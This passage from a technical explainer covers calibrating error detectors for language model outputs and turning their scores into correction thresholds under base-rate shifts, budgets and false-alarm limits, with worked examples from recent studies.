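The parameter A stretches or squeezes the scores, as temperature does, and B shifts them all up or down. Agnihotri and Kapoor found that about 100 labelled examples were enough for their detector, a large language model adapted to answer multiple-choice questions about a piece of work. Their company built the model, so an independent replication would be useful.

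**Isotonic regression** assumes only that a higher score never means a lower chance of error. It sorts the items by score and merges neighbouring groups whenever the higher-scoring group has a lower error rate. Each final group's error rate then becomes the probability for every item in it. This can correct distortions that the other two methods can't, but each group needs enough items for its error rate to be reliable. Items in the same group also become tied, so a system that ranks items should keep the original scores.

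Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, compared Platt scaling and isotonic regression on probes that judge whether a medical answer is correct. They used four language models and four writing styles, fitting each method on about 100 items and testing it on another 100. The average ECE fell from 0.341 for the raw scores to 0.135 with Platt scaling and 0.234 with isotonic regression. They suspect isotonic regression overfitted the small sample. With so few test items, much of the remaining 0.135 could be due to chance.

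Platt scaling is a sensible default with a few hundred labels, and isotonic regression becomes an option with thousands. Both methods need enough errors among those labels. At a 2% error rate, 100 randomly chosen steps contain about two errors, which is far too few to fit either method. Getting 50 errors would take about 2,500 random steps.

The choice of detector also affects how much rescaling is needed. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared probes trained on 600 examples per subject and found that linear probes were better calibrated than small neural networks in every subject. It attributes the difference mainly to overfitting.

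Rescaling the scores can't fix a detector that ranks items badly. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (2026), which proposes a more flexible calibration method, acknowledges that its results are limited by the quality of the original model's ranking. If right and wrong items get similar scores, the calibrated probability of error for all of them is close to the base rate, and few will pass a high break-even threshold.

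### Correct for the real error rate

Developers often train detectors on data with a much higher proportion of errors than the detectors will encounter in use. If 2% of steps are wrong, a random sample of 10,000 contains about 200 errors. They therefore collect extra errors, make them artificially or give them more weight. Mishra and colleagues paired each correct answer with a wrong one, so half of their examples were errors.

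This helps the detector learn what errors look like, but it also teaches it that errors are common. Bayes' rule gives the correction. The odds that an item is wrong are the product of two things: the odds before looking at the item, which come from the base rate, and the strength of the evidence in the item itself. If the evidence means the same thing in training and in use, only the first part needs replacing:

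real odds of error = score's odds × (real base-rate odds / training base-rate odds)

Take a detector trained on half errors that gives a step a score of 0.9, when the real error rate is 2%.

1. The score's odds are 0.9 / 0.1 = 9.
2. The training odds are 0.5 / 0.5 = 1, and the real odds are 0.02 / 0.98 = 1/49.
3. The corrected odds are 9 × 1/49, or about 0.184.
4. Converting back to a probability gives 0.184 / 1.184, or about 0.16.

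So a step with a score of 0.9 is still probably correct. Running the calculation backwards gives the raw threshold for a chosen probability. A true probability of 0.8 has odds of 4, which correspond to raw odds of 4 × 49 = 196, or a raw score of about 0.995.

The table does this for several break-even probabilities and error rates, always for a detector trained on half errors.

| Break-even probability | Raw threshold, 2% errors | Raw threshold, 10% errors | Raw threshold, 30% errors |
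|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| 0.20 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 0.80 | 0.995 | 0.97 | 0.90 |

A raw threshold of 0.9 can therefore be strict or lax, depending on how common errors are. When 30% of items are wrong, it flags those with at least an 80% chance of being wrong. When 2% are wrong, it flags those with at least a 16% chance, which is close to the break-even point for the free intervention with good repair in the previous section.

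When errors are rare, small differences between high scores correspond to large differences in the probability of error. At a 2% error rate, raw scores of 0.99, 0.995 and 0.999 correspond to probabilities of 0.67, 0.80 and 0.95. Rounding scores to two decimal places loses most of this information, so storing the log-odds is safer.

The base-rate correction needs a calibrated score and a measurement of the real error rate. If only 75% of the items scored 0.9 were wrong in the half-and-half data, the starting odds are 3 rather than 9, and the final probability is 6% rather than 16%. The score therefore needs calibrating on held-out data with the same half-and-half mix before the correction. Finding 20 errors in 1,000 random steps gives a 95% interval for the real error rate of about 1.3% to 3.1%, which puts the probability of error for a calibrated score of 0.9 anywhere from 11% to 22%.

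Someone using Platt scaling can also make the correction twice. In log-odds, moving from 50% errors to 2% subtracts 3.89 from every score, and B in Platt scaling makes this kind of shift. If B is fitted to a random sample from real use, it already includes the shift, and subtracting 3.89 again would turn 16% into 0.4%. Temperature scaling can't make the shift because it leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged, while the correct probability is 0.02.

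### When training errors don't look like real ones

The base-rate correction assumes that wrong and correct items each look the way they did in training, and that only their proportions have changed. Training on artificial errors can easily break this assumption. A number swapped at random in a calculation may be obvious, while a model's own mistakes tend to be plausible, since the model assigned them enough probability to generate them.

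Suppose 80% of the artificial errors score 0.9 or higher, along with 5% of correct items. With a real error rate of 2%, the correction gives an item in that range a 25% chance of being wrong. If only 20% of the model's natural errors score that high, the true chance is about 8%, but the correction still gives 25% because it doesn't use the scores of natural errors.

Mishra and colleagues found signs that the way wrong answers are written affects how well a probe performs. Their wrong answers came from exam questions, where they are written to be tempting. When the researchers applied their probes to two other sets of medical questions, the average AUROC fell by 0.12 on one and 0.21 on the other. Rewriting questions from the harder set in the style of the original made almost no difference. Neither topic nor writing style fully explained the drops, which left the construction of the questions,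 most plausibly the wrong answers, as the main remaining explanation. They didn't test that directly, and they leave open how exam-style wrong answers compare with a model's spontaneous mistakes.

Artificial errors can still be useful for training, where there may be no other way to get enough examples, but calibration should use errors the model actually made. If labelling is expensive, reviewers can focus on high-scoring items, as long as they record how they chose the sample and weight the results to match normal use.

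### New tasks, new models and later steps

Even a careful calibration can fail when the tasks change. Park and colleagues tested one process reward model on solutions from six language models. Its expected calibration error ranged from 0.10 to 0.28 on a standard set of mathematics problems, and from 0.24 to 0.51 on harder competition problems. On both sets, it usually overestimated the chance of reaching a correct answer.

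Treated as an error detector, this reward model gives scores that are too low, so the system would intervene too rarely. Training on extra errors makes scores too high, so the system would intervene too often. Raising the threshold "to be safe" would help in the second case but make the first worse.

Park and colleagues also showed that such mistakes can greatly reduce the number of problems a model solves. They used the predicted chance of success to decide how many solutions to sample for each problem, up to 64. With uncalibrated scores, the system stopped after about one sample, and a small Llama model got 23% of the standard problems right. With calibrated scores, it used 64% of the allowed samples and got 46% right, close to the 48% it reached with all 64. The calibrated version used a low estimate of success, so some of the improvement came from caution and not only from more accurate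 scores.

Temperature scaling, isotonic regression and a simpler binning method typically failed on the competition problems. They adjust every item with a given score in the same way, which doesn't work if the same score corresponds to different chances of success on easy and hard problems. Park and colleagues instead retrained the last layer of the reward model on 500 problems, using repeated attempts from each partial solution to estimate its chance of success. This brought the expected calibration error (ECE) on competition problems below 0.10 for all six models.

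A change of generator causes trouble of its own. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, split a reward model's error into two parts:

score − current model's success rate = (score − old model's success rate) + (old model's success rate − current model's success rate)

The score can be wrong because the reward model is inaccurate, which more training data can reduce. It can also be wrong because the generator has changed, and this error remains even if the reward model is perfect. If the old generator could correctly finish a partial solution 80% of the time and the new one can do so only 50% of the time, a score that was exactly right for the old generator is 30 percentage points too high for the new one. When Qiao and colleagues switched to a weaker generator, the scores were too high even on familiar kinds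 of problem. Replacing the generator is therefore a reason to recalibrate, even if the detector and the task stay the same.

Some calibrations stay reasonably accurate when applied to a new model. Agnihotri and Kapoor fitted their detector's calibration to answers from other models, then froze it while training a new model. The detector's ECE on the new model's answers was 0.074, about half that of the same underlying model without their adaptation. The gap between its scores and the true success rate also stayed stable during training. But on problems the new model mostly failed, the detector overestimated the chance of success, predicting 0.28 on average when the true rate was 0.17.

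In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026), one calibration method did well on familiar data but did worse than the raw word probabilities when transferred from one set of mathematics problems to another. A low calibration error on the original data is therefore weak evidence that a method will be well calibrated on a new dataset.

AI-text detectors, which estimate whether a machine wrote a passage, are an older parallel. *RAID* (Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested 12 of them with a threshold of 0.5. Most of the open detectors wrongly flagged 3% to 23% of human writing, and two flagged more than 95%, while the four commercial ones flagged less than 1.5%. To keep false alarms at 5%, one detector needed a threshold of 0.032 on news and 0.998 on poetry.

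Newer detectors still have this problem. Stowe and Patil (2026), in *Spotlights and Blindspots*, ran 15 versions of openly available detectors on three new collections of human writing. All but three misclassified at least 15% of at least one collection, and those three missed at least half of the machine-written text in other data. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, found no false alarms from two commercial detectors on research abstracts from 2013 to 2015. On abstracts from 2023 to 2025, one of them flagged 2% in chemistry and 27% in theology at the same threshold. Some of those authors may have used AI, so the flags aren't confirmed false alarms.

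Position in the text can matter in the same way. If half of the detector's training examples were errors, but only 1% of early steps and 5% of late steps are wrong in use, a raw score of 0.9 means an 8% chance of error early on and a 32% chance later, provided the scores don't already reflect position. A single calibration for the whole text would overestimate the chance of error in early steps and underestimate it in late ones.

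A detector can also learn to track position in the text instead of errors. In *Have I Seen Enough?*, Ben-Ami, Cohen and Baskin (2026) trained probes to recognise when a video model has seen enough to answer a question. When all the "not enough" examples came from before the key moment, elapsed time alone separated them from the "enough" examples with an AUROC of 0.95. When some "not enough" examples also came from after that moment, the AUROC fell to 0.53, barely better than chance. An error detector could learn the same shortcut if most of the errors in its training data come late in the text.

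The remedy is to train on correct and incorrect steps from every part of the text, then draw separate reliability diagrams for early, middle and late steps. If the diagrams differ, Platt scaling can take position as an extra input. This makes each step's probability more accurate, but it doesn't limit how often a long, fully correct answer triggers at least one false alarm.

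## Turn a correction budget into a threshold

With unlimited corrections, the threshold is the break-even probability. A budget can raise it. If 30% of answers have more than the break-even chance of being wrong but the budget allows the system to regenerate only 10%, it should make only the most valuable third of the worthwhile corrections.

The budget here is an average over many answers, such as 10% of all answers or 500 human reviews per 10,000, so a batch may use a little more or less. A strict limit on corrections within a single answer is more difficult to handle, because the system must decide whether to make each correction before it has seen all the scores.

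### Read the threshold off the sorted scores

1. Run the detector on held-out items that resemble those in real use, and record the scores.
2. Sort the scores from highest to lowest.
3. Go down the list as far as the budget allows. With 2,000 answers and a budget of 10%, the 200th score is the budget threshold.
4. Work out the break-even threshold on the same scale.
5. Store the higher of the two thresholds and apply it to every new item.

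The first three steps need no labels, so the sample can be large. A threshold set to flag 10% of a sample of 2,000 answers will flag roughly 8.7% to 11.3% of new ones, if the new answers are similar. With 200 answers, the range is about 6% to 14%.

Only the break-even threshold needs calibrated scores. Labeling a few dozen items that score just above the budget threshold is a quick way to find out which threshold is higher. If the fraction that are wrong is well above the break-even probability, the budget is the tighter limit, and precise calibration would not change the threshold used.

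The sample must use the same unit as the budget. If the budget limits the share of answers that receive a correction, but the detector scores individual steps, the sorted list should contain each answer's highest step score. One correction can also lead to others, because the detector scores the regenerated text too. A trial with corrections switched on will show whether actual use matches the budget.

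Isotonic regression often produces tied scores, so the system needs a rule for breaking ties. Suppose 7% of items score above 0.62 and another 6% score exactly 0.62. A 10% budget then covers only half of the tied items. The system can choose that half at random or by their original scores.

Luedtke and van der Laan (2016), in *Optimal Individualized Treatments in Resource-Limited Settings*, proved that the stricter threshold is optimal for a medical version of this problem, in which a treatment is available to only a fixed share of patients and doctors can estimate how much each patient would benefit. The best rule treats patients whose expected benefit exceeds both zero and the level at which the supply runs out. It chooses randomly among patients tied at that level.

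Their rule ranks patients by expected benefit, not by how ill they are. In error correction, ranking by expected gain gives the same order as ranking by probability of error if the repair rate, damage rate and costs are the same for every item, because expected gain then rises with the probability of error. Otherwise the system should sort by expected gain. With R = 0.6, D = 0.1 and equal intervention costs, a step with a 60% chance of being wrong and a repair value of 3 should come before one with a 90% chance of being wrong and a repair value of 1.

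When the budget is generous, the break-even threshold is the higher of the two, so some of the budget should go unused. In *When Self-Verification Hurts* (2026), for example, a financial question-answering system predicts how much of what a question requires is missing from a draft answer, and repairs the draft only if the prediction exceeds the break-even level.

| Benchmark | Recovery rate | Damage rate | Break-even | Drafts repaired |
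|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinRank | 14.2% | 9.5% | 0.40 | 62.7% |
| Fin-RATE | 11.5% | 8.9% | 0.44 | 55.4% |
| FinQA | 6.8% | 8.1% | 0.54 | 44.1% |

Repairing only these drafts covered 0.8 to 1.5 percentage points more of the requirements than repairing every draft. A budget of 70% would have changed nothing on any of the three benchmarks, but a budget of 10% would have replaced the break-even threshold on all three. On FinRank, the right threshold would then have been well above 0.40.

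### The price of a scarce correction

A limit on the number of corrections works like a higher cost, because a correction spent on one item is unavailable for another. Writing that lost benefit as a separate price, rather than as part of c, turns the break-even formula into

p > (D × L + c + price) / (R × V + D × L)

The right penalty per correction makes the expected number of corrections equal the budget. This example uses R = 0.6, D = 0.1, c = 0.3 and V = L = 1, with invented figures for how many answers pass each threshold.

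| Price | Threshold | Answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.57 | 30% |
| 0.1 | 0.71 | 18% |
| 0.2 | 0.86 | 10% |
| 0.3 | 1.00 | 0% |

With a budget of 10%, the minimum expected gain after the cost of correcting rises from zero to 0.2, and the threshold rises from 0.57 to 0.86. Every flagged answer meets that minimum and no unflagged answer exceeds it, so swapping one for the other can't increase the total gain. If the budget were 40%, the system would have corrections to spare even at the break-even threshold of 0.57, so the minimum would stay at zero.

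The team can find the same threshold by sorting the scores, without calculating a price, but the price helps it decide whether the budget is the right size. At a price of 0.2, one more correction is worth a fifth of a repair after subtracting its cost. Expanding capacity is worthwhile if it takes less than that per added correction.

Economists call this a shadow price. *The Shadow Price of Reasoning* (2026) uses the same idea to divide a language model's fixed supply of reasoning tokens among a batch of questions. It solves for the price at which total demand for tokens equals the supply. A question gets no tokens if its first useful tokens are worth less than that price.

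The penalty for using the budget can also be set by trial and error. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026) describes a system for labelling online shopping queries that decides which ones need computation-heavy reasoning. During training, the penalty rises when expected computation exceeds the target and falls when it is below the target. The final penalty becomes part of the threshold in use. The system uses separate thresholds for referrals to human reviewers, which makes sense because reviewers and computation are different scarce resources. A system with plenty of computation and few reviewers might need a low threshold for regenerating an answer and a high one for asking a person.

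Hospitals faced limited capacity before designers of language model systems did. In *A framework for making predictive models useful in practice*, Jung, Kashyap and colleagues (2020) studied a model that predicts whether a newly admitted patient will die within 12 months. Staff would offer a conversation about wishes for future care to patients whose predicted risk was above a threshold. The study assumed that an unnecessary conversation costs $3,324 and a missed one loses $8,472 in savings. These figures imply a break-even probability of 0.28, so a threshold of 0.5 would be too high if staff time were unlimited.

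The hospital admitted about nine such patients a day. In simulations, capacity for one conversation a day captured just under half of the possible benefit, and capacity for five captured nearly all of it. The value of an additional slot therefore fell quickly as capacity grew. At every capacity tested, a follow-up service for missed patients that succeeded half the time added more benefit than one more daily slot on the ward.

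The simulation probably understates the harm from limited capacity, because it capped only the number of correctly flagged patients. On a real ward, false alarms would also use up capacity, so a loose threshold would look worse.

*Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models* (Singh, Shah and Vickers, 2023) gives formulas for the benefit that remains under such limits. In one example, a hospital has three free intensive-care beds. Letting it convert surgical beds for patients at very high risk recovered some of the lost benefit, but each false alarm then did more harm. An error-correction system with an expensive overflow option, such as a second reviewer on call, similarly needs a higher threshold for using that option than for making ordinary corrections.

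### From budget to threshold on school mathematics

In *Detection Is Not Enough*, Hegde (2026) carried out the whole procedure on GSM8K. The generator was LLaMA-2-7B-chat, an open model from 2023 that solved 367 of the 1,319 test problems (27.8%) on the first attempt.

The detector used a computer algebra program to check the equations in each written solution. It also checked whether the solution used the numbers in the question, whether it calculated the quantity the question asked for, and whether it relied on unexplained numbers. A classifier combined these signals with word frequencies to score how likely the final answer was to be wrong. Its AUROC was 0.781 on training problems held out of each fit, 0.770 on a development set of 400 problems, and 0.741 on the test set.

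When the detector flagged a solution, the model retried the problem, and its new answer replaced the old one. The retry prompt included worked examples chosen to match a diagnosis of the error. On the training problems, retries repaired 16.1% of wrong answers and damaged 76.5% of correct ones. If a retry carries no penalty of its own and a damaged answer counts as much as a repaired one, the break-even precision is 0.765 / (0.161 + 0.765), or 82.6%.

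Hegde then calculated the threshold and expected gain for six budgets, using the first attempts at 1,500 training problems. The differences in counts between consecutive rows give the precision of the added flags.

| Budget | Flags | Threshold | Precision of all flags | Precision of added flags | Expected net gain (answers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 150 | 0.90 | 97.3% | 97.3% | +20.4 |
| 20% | 300 | 0.83 | 95.7% | 94.0% | +36.3 |
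| 40% | 600 | 0.683 | 90.7% | 85.7% | +44.7 |
| 50% | 750 | 0.60 | 88.0% | 77.3% | +37.4 |
| 70% | 1,050 | 0.48 | 82.1% | 67.3% | −5.0 |
| 100% | 1,500 | 0.13 | 71.2% | 45.8% | −158.5 |

Of these budgets, 40% gives the largest gain, with a threshold of 0.683. A team with a 10% budget should use 0.90 and accept the smaller gain. A team with a 70% budget should still use 0.683 and leave the rest of its budget unused, because lowering the threshold to 0.48 would break more answers than it fixed, and the default of 0.5 would be nearly as bad.

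### Judge a budget by its last corrections

At a budget of 50%, the precision of all flags is 88.0%, above the break-even of 82.6%, but the expected gain is 7.3 answers lower than at 40%. As in the 1,000-step example, the average precision doesn't show how inaccurate the added flags are.

Going from 600 to 750 flags adds 116 wrong answers and 34 correct ones. Retries should repair 16.1% of the 116, or about 18.7, and damage 76.5% of the 34, or about 26.0. Only 77.3% of the added flags mark wrong answers, below the break-even of 82.6%. A team that kept lowering the threshold until average precision fell to 82.6% would end up near a budget of 70% with no net gain.

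By the same reasoning, even a 40% budget may be slightly too high. The flags between 300 and 600 are right 85.7% of the time on average, but the last of them are less accurate than that. Drawing a straight line between neighbouring groups puts the best budget near 35%. Switching to it isn't worthwhile, since it would gain less than one correct answer in 1,500. The difference is small because the gains and losses from moving the threshold almost cancel when it is near its best value.

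The threshold of 0.683 is a detector score and the break-even of 82.6% is an error rate, so they can't be compared directly. Among solutions that scored between 0.60 and 0.683, 77.3% were wrong, rising to 85.7% among those that scored between 0.683 and 0.83. A score of 0.683 therefore corresponds to an error rate of around 82%, which is almost exactly the break-even.

Someone who treated the score as a probability would set the threshold at 0.826 instead. That is close to the row for a 20% budget, where the expected gain is 36.3 answers rather than 44.7. If the budget were only 20%, though, this mistake would do no harm, because the budget would require a threshold of 0.83 anyway.

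### What happened on the test problems

Hegde applied the stored threshold of 0.683 to the test set. It flagged 540 of the 1,319 problems, or 40.9%, which was very close to the budget.

Accuracy rose much less than expected. Of the 540 flagged answers, 473 were wrong and 67 were correct, a precision of 87.6%. Retrying corrected 58 of the wrong answers but made 50 of the correct ones wrong. The net gain of eight answers raised accuracy from 27.8% to 28.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.50).

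Based on the training figures, 540 flags should have gained about 40 correct answers. Lower precision on the test set accounts for roughly 15 of the 32 missing answers, and a drop in the repair rate from 16.1% to 12.3% accounts for nearly all of the other 17. Hegde attributes that drop to less accurate diagnoses. In training, the diagnoses came from a set of rules and were almost always right, but on the test set they came from a classifier and were right only 59% of the time.

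The lower repair rate also raised the break-even precision from 82.6% to 85.9%. The detector's precision was 87.6%, only 1.7 points higher. The sample is too small to establish even that margin, because given the 95% intervals for the repair and damage rates, the break-even precision could be anywhere from about 80% to 90%.

If the training table had used the test set's repair and damage rates, the expected gain would have been about 25 answers at both the 20% and 40% budgets. A conservative threshold would therefore have avoided 300 retries, half of the total, without lowering the expected gain. When R and D are uncertain, the smaller budget also loses less if the intervention turns out to be worse than the pilot suggested, an advantage that the original table doesn't show.

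Hegde estimates that with the 40% budget, a perfect detector, flagging only wrong answers, would have gained 66 correct answers from 540 retries. Doubling the repair rate with the existing detector would have gained the same number, and a repair rate of 50% would have gained 187. These estimates assume that the newly flagged errors are as easy to repair as the current ones, which may be optimistic. About two thirds of the model's wrong solutions contained no false equation. In these, the model had usually misunderstood the problem or chosen the wrong plan, so a retry could reuse little of the solution.

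Flagging seemed to work better than choosing problems at random. On the development set, retrying flagged answers raised accuracy by 4.8 points, while retrying the same number of randomly chosen answers lowered it by 2.7 points. Hegde treats this only as supporting evidence because the detector was calibrated partly on that set.

LLaMA-2-7B-chat is weak by current standards. It got 71.2% of the training problems wrong on its first attempt, which makes it easy for a detector to reach high precision. A stronger model that fails on 5% of problems would need a far smaller correction budget, even with the same repair and damage rates.

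### When the same score means different things

Ranking all items in one list by score assumes that a higher-scoring item is a better use of a correction, whatever its type. Yang (2026), in *Heteroskedastic Signals in Budgeted LLM Verification*, tested this assumption on programming problems (MBPP) and mathematics problems (MATH). The budget was a share of the cost of verifying every answer, so the system could verify only some of them.

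Yang divided each answer's uncertainty score by the cost of checking it, because some checks cost more than others. The basic method set the threshold at a running quantile of the scores seen so far. A second method learned how to weight the uncertainty signals and adjusted a penalty on verification as answers came in. A third sorted answers into four groups by cost and kept a separate running quantile for each. The table gives the share of verified answers that were wrong, with a budget of 10%.

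| Task and model | Random choice | One quantile | Learned weights and price | Quantile per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, Qwen3-8B | 55.1% | 63.6% | 59.7% | 67.1% |
| MBPP, LLaMA3-8B | 63.0% | 71.2% | 68.9% | 88.2% |
| MBPP, GPT-4o-mini | 51.3% | 51.1% | 52.4% | 59.2% |
| MATH, Qwen3-8B | 24.2% | 52.4% | 35.6% | 32.2% |
| MATH, LLaMA3-8B | 60.5% | 84.8% | 73.4% | 79.9% |

Separate quantiles helped on all the programming tests, by up to 17 points, and hurt on both mathematics tests, by up to 20. The more elaborate learning method beat the single quantile in only one row, by about a point. Because it changed both the weights and the correction penalty, the results don't show which change caused the weaker results, but they give little reason to replace a simple quantile with a more complicated method.

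Separate quantiles give every group the same share of the budget. That makes sense if scores from different groups aren't comparable, but wastes corrections if one group contains more detectable errors. With enough labels, it is better to calibrate each group separately and apply one threshold to the expected gain per unit of cost. Without enough labels, Yang suggests trying both methods on a small labelled sample and using separate quantiles only if they do at least as well and the groups clearly differ.

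Yang's results also show that the value of a larger budget can fall quickly. For Qwen3-8B on MATH, doubling the budget from 10% to 20% lowered the single quantile's precision from 52.4% to 38.4%. If the number of verified answers also doubled, only about 24% of the added answers were wrong, which is no better than choosing at random.

A running quantile can hide a rise in the generator's error rate. If the generator suddenly makes twice as many mistakes, the scores rise, the threshold rises with them, and the system still flags 10% of answers, so more errors get through. A fixed threshold would flag more answers and exceed the budget, which would at least make the change visible.

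### Thresholds that adjust to hold error rates down

*When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani et al., 2026) presents a method for teams that would rather fix the error rate and let the number of expensive checks vary. A weak verifier, such as a learned detector, scores every answer. The system can then accept the answer, reject it, or send it to a strong verifier, such as a person or a program that runs the code. The strong verifier is reliable but expensive.

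Rejection changes the shape of the rule. If an answer is almost certainly wrong, the system can reject it without paying to confirm the fact, so strong checks are most useful for answers in the middle. Let a strong check cost 1, a wrongly accepted answer cost A, and a wrongly rejected answer cost B. For a calibrated probability of error p, accepting has an expected cost of A × p and rejecting has an expected cost of B × (1 − p). The strong check is the cheapest option when

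1/A ≤ p ≤ 1 − 1/B

If A is 10, B is 4 and the effective cost of a check is 1, the system should check answers with a probability of error between 0.10 and 0.75. A limited budget narrows this range by raising the effective cost of a check. At an effective cost of 2, the range is 0.20 to 0.50. At 3, no answer is worth checking, and the system should accept answers with a probability of error below about 0.29 and reject the rest.

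In practice, the scores may not be calibrated and the questions may change, so Kiyani and colleagues let the two thresholds move. The user sets one limit on the share of wrong answers that the system accepts and another on the share of correct answers that it rejects. Suppose both limits are 5%. When a strong check finds a wrong answer that scored low enough to be accepted, the system makes the acceptance threshold stricter. When the wrong answer scored too high to be accepted, the system relaxes the threshold by one nineteenth as much. These movements balance when one wrong answer in 20 falls in the acceptance range. The rejection threshold works the same way, using correct answers.

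The method also has to check a small random sample of the answers it would otherwise accept or reject without checking. Without these checks, it could accept wrong answers indefinitely without detecting them. It gives each sampled answer more weight to account for the unchecked ones. If it checks one in ten, each result moves the threshold ten times as far as it would if the method checked them all.

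Kiyani and colleagues prove a bound on how far the error rates can stray from their targets for any stream of questions, but the bound can be loose. With 1,000 wrong answers, random checks on 10% of confident decisions and a typical step size of 0.05, it allows an error rate about 35 percentage points above the target. In the experiments, the error rates were much closer to their targets, ending between 4.3% and 5.3% on mathematics problems with targets of 5%.

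They also tested the method on small Sudoku puzzles, where a language model proposed one digit at a time and the strong verifier could confirm or reject each one.

| Target for both error rates | Puzzles solved | Strong checks per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| No strong checks | 33.6% | 0 |
| 20% | 36.2% | 0.76 |
| 10% | 39.0% | 1.24 |
| 5% | 42.1% | 2.06 |
| 1% | 43.1% | 2.87 |
| Check every digit | 44.2% | 5.32 |

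A team with a budget of about two strong checks per puzzle could find the row in this table closest to that number and choose its target, 5%. Increasing the checks per puzzle from 1.24 to 2.06 solved 3.1 more puzzles in 100, while increasing them from 2.87 to 5.32 solved only 1.1 more.

The thresholds changed a lot between targets. Converted to error scores, the final thresholds for the 10% target gave strong checks to digits that scored between 0.20 and 0.76. The 5% target widened that range to between 0.012 and 0.853. A threshold as low as 0.012 is reasonable here because a strong check leaves a correct digit alone, and one wrong digit can make the whole puzzle unsolvable. It would be far too low for an intervention that damages correct work.

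The savings depend on how often the weak verifier gives a decisive score. Its scores were less decisive on the hardest mathematics problems, where the method reached 60% accuracy with two strong checks per problem. Running a strong check on every answer reached 63.5% with 2.8 checks per problem.

*Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (Hajihashemi and Shen, 2026) extends the method to several weak verifiers with different costs. The system learns which verifier to use and keeps a separate pair of thresholds for each, since the same score can mean different things from different verifiers. On mathematics, logic and factual questions, it was more accurate and cost less than the original method with either of the two weak verifiers tested.

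## Limit false alarms over a whole generation

A budget limits how many corrections a system makes, but not how many correct generations they affect. An intervention cannot improve a fully correct generation, yet a single false alarm anywhere in it is enough to trigger one. The generation-level false-alarm rate is the share of fully correct generations with at least one false alarm. It rises with the number of checks, so a threshold that rarely causes a false alarm on a single token can still cause one in many page-long generations.

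### How checks add up

Suppose each check on correct text has a chance q of a false alarm, and the checks are independent. All n checks stay silent with probability (1 − q)^n, so

generation-level false-alarm rate = 1 − (1 − q)^n

With q at 1%, the probability that a fully correct 120-token text raises no flags is 0.99^120, or about 0.30, so about 70% of such texts raise at least one. Reducing that share to 1% requires a q of about 0.000084, or one false alarm per 12,000 correct tokens.

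| False-alarm rate per check | 20 checks | 120 checks | 1,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 70% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 11% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 10% |

Real checks are not independent, because neighbouring tokens share nearly all of their context and their scores tend to rise and fall together. Gao (2026) points out in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that without independence, the generation-level rate can be anywhere from q to n × q, capped at 100%. For 120 tokens at 1% each, that range is 1% to 100%. If the tokens behaved like 12 independent blocks of ten, the rate would be 11%. The average is 1.2 false alarms per correct text in every case, but correlation concentrates them in fewer texts. The product formula is therefore only a guide, and the rate has to be measured on whole texts because collecting more token-level data doesn't help.

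A false-alarm limit may also need to cover more than one answer. If an agent attempts a task up to ten times, the detector can interrupt the same user up to ten times. Gao calculates that a 5% false-alarm rate per attempt gives a 40% chance of at least one false alarm over ten attempts, if the attempts are independent.

### Calibrate on the highest score

The detector flags a text exactly when the text's highest error score reaches the threshold. Calibration therefore needs only the highest score from each text, which already reflects the number of checks and how correlated they were.

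1. Generate held-out texts that resemble those in real use, with corrections switched off.
2. Label each text and keep only the fully correct ones.
3. Run the detector at every point where it will run in service, and record the highest error score in each text.
4. Sort these highest scores from largest to smallest.
5. Decide how many of the texts, k, may raise a false alarm.
6. Set the threshold just above score number k + 1 in the list, so that at most k texts are at or above it.
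7. If the break-even or budget threshold is higher, use that one instead.

Switching corrections off is safe because they don't affect the text before the first flag. The number of texts to generate depends on the model's accuracy. Producing 100 correct answers takes about 111 attempts with a model that is right 90% of the time and about 385 with one that is right 26% of the time.

In the fifth step, allowing five alarms on 100 correct texts may not be strict enough to meet a 5% target on new texts. The threshold was fitted to those 100 texts, so it will do slightly worse on new ones, and the sample may by chance have triggered fewer alarms than is typical.

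### An average guarantee and a stronger one

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, compare two ways to allow for this. The first is conformal risk control, a general method from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*. For false alarms it comes down to choosing the largest k for which

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ target

where n is the number of correct calibration texts. With 100 texts and a 5% target, k is 4.

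The argument relies on exchangeability. Texts are exchangeable if shuffling their order doesn't change the probability of any outcome. This holds for independent draws from one source, but not for answers to last year's questions combined with an answer to a new kind of question. If the new correct text is exchangeable with the 100 calibration texts, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the combined ranking. The text raises an alarm only if that score lands in the top five, so the probability of a false alarm is 5/101, or just under 5%.

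That 5% is an average over possible calibration sets. An unlucky set can produce a threshold with a true rate of 7% or 8%, while other sets produce rates below 5%. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on a model that outlines polyps in medical images, setting a 10% limit on the share of polyp pixels it missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average share missed was 9.9%, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. Many individual splits must have exceeded 10%, though some of the spread comes from the test images.

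The second method computes an upper confidence bound on the false-alarm rate and requires that bound to be below the target. At 95% confidence, no more than one calibration set in 20 should give a threshold that breaks the limit. For a yes-or-no outcome such as "raised an alarm", the exact binomial bound provides this guarantee. One alarm in 100 gives an upper bound of 4.7%, which passes, and two give 6.2%, which fails.

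To compare the rules, suppose the six largest of the 100 highest scores are 0.97, 0.94, 0.91, 0.88, 0.86 and 0.83.

| Rule | Alarms allowed in 100 | Threshold just above | Expected rate on new texts | Chance that the true rate exceeds 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 5 | 0.83 | 5.9% | 62% |
| Conformal risk control | 4 | 0.86 | 5.0% | 44% |
| Exact binomial bound, 95% | 1 | 0.94 | 2.0% | 4% |

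The last two columns hold for any detector with no tied scores if the texts are drawn independently from the same source. Gao notes that the confidence bound requires this independence, while the average guarantee requires only exchangeability.

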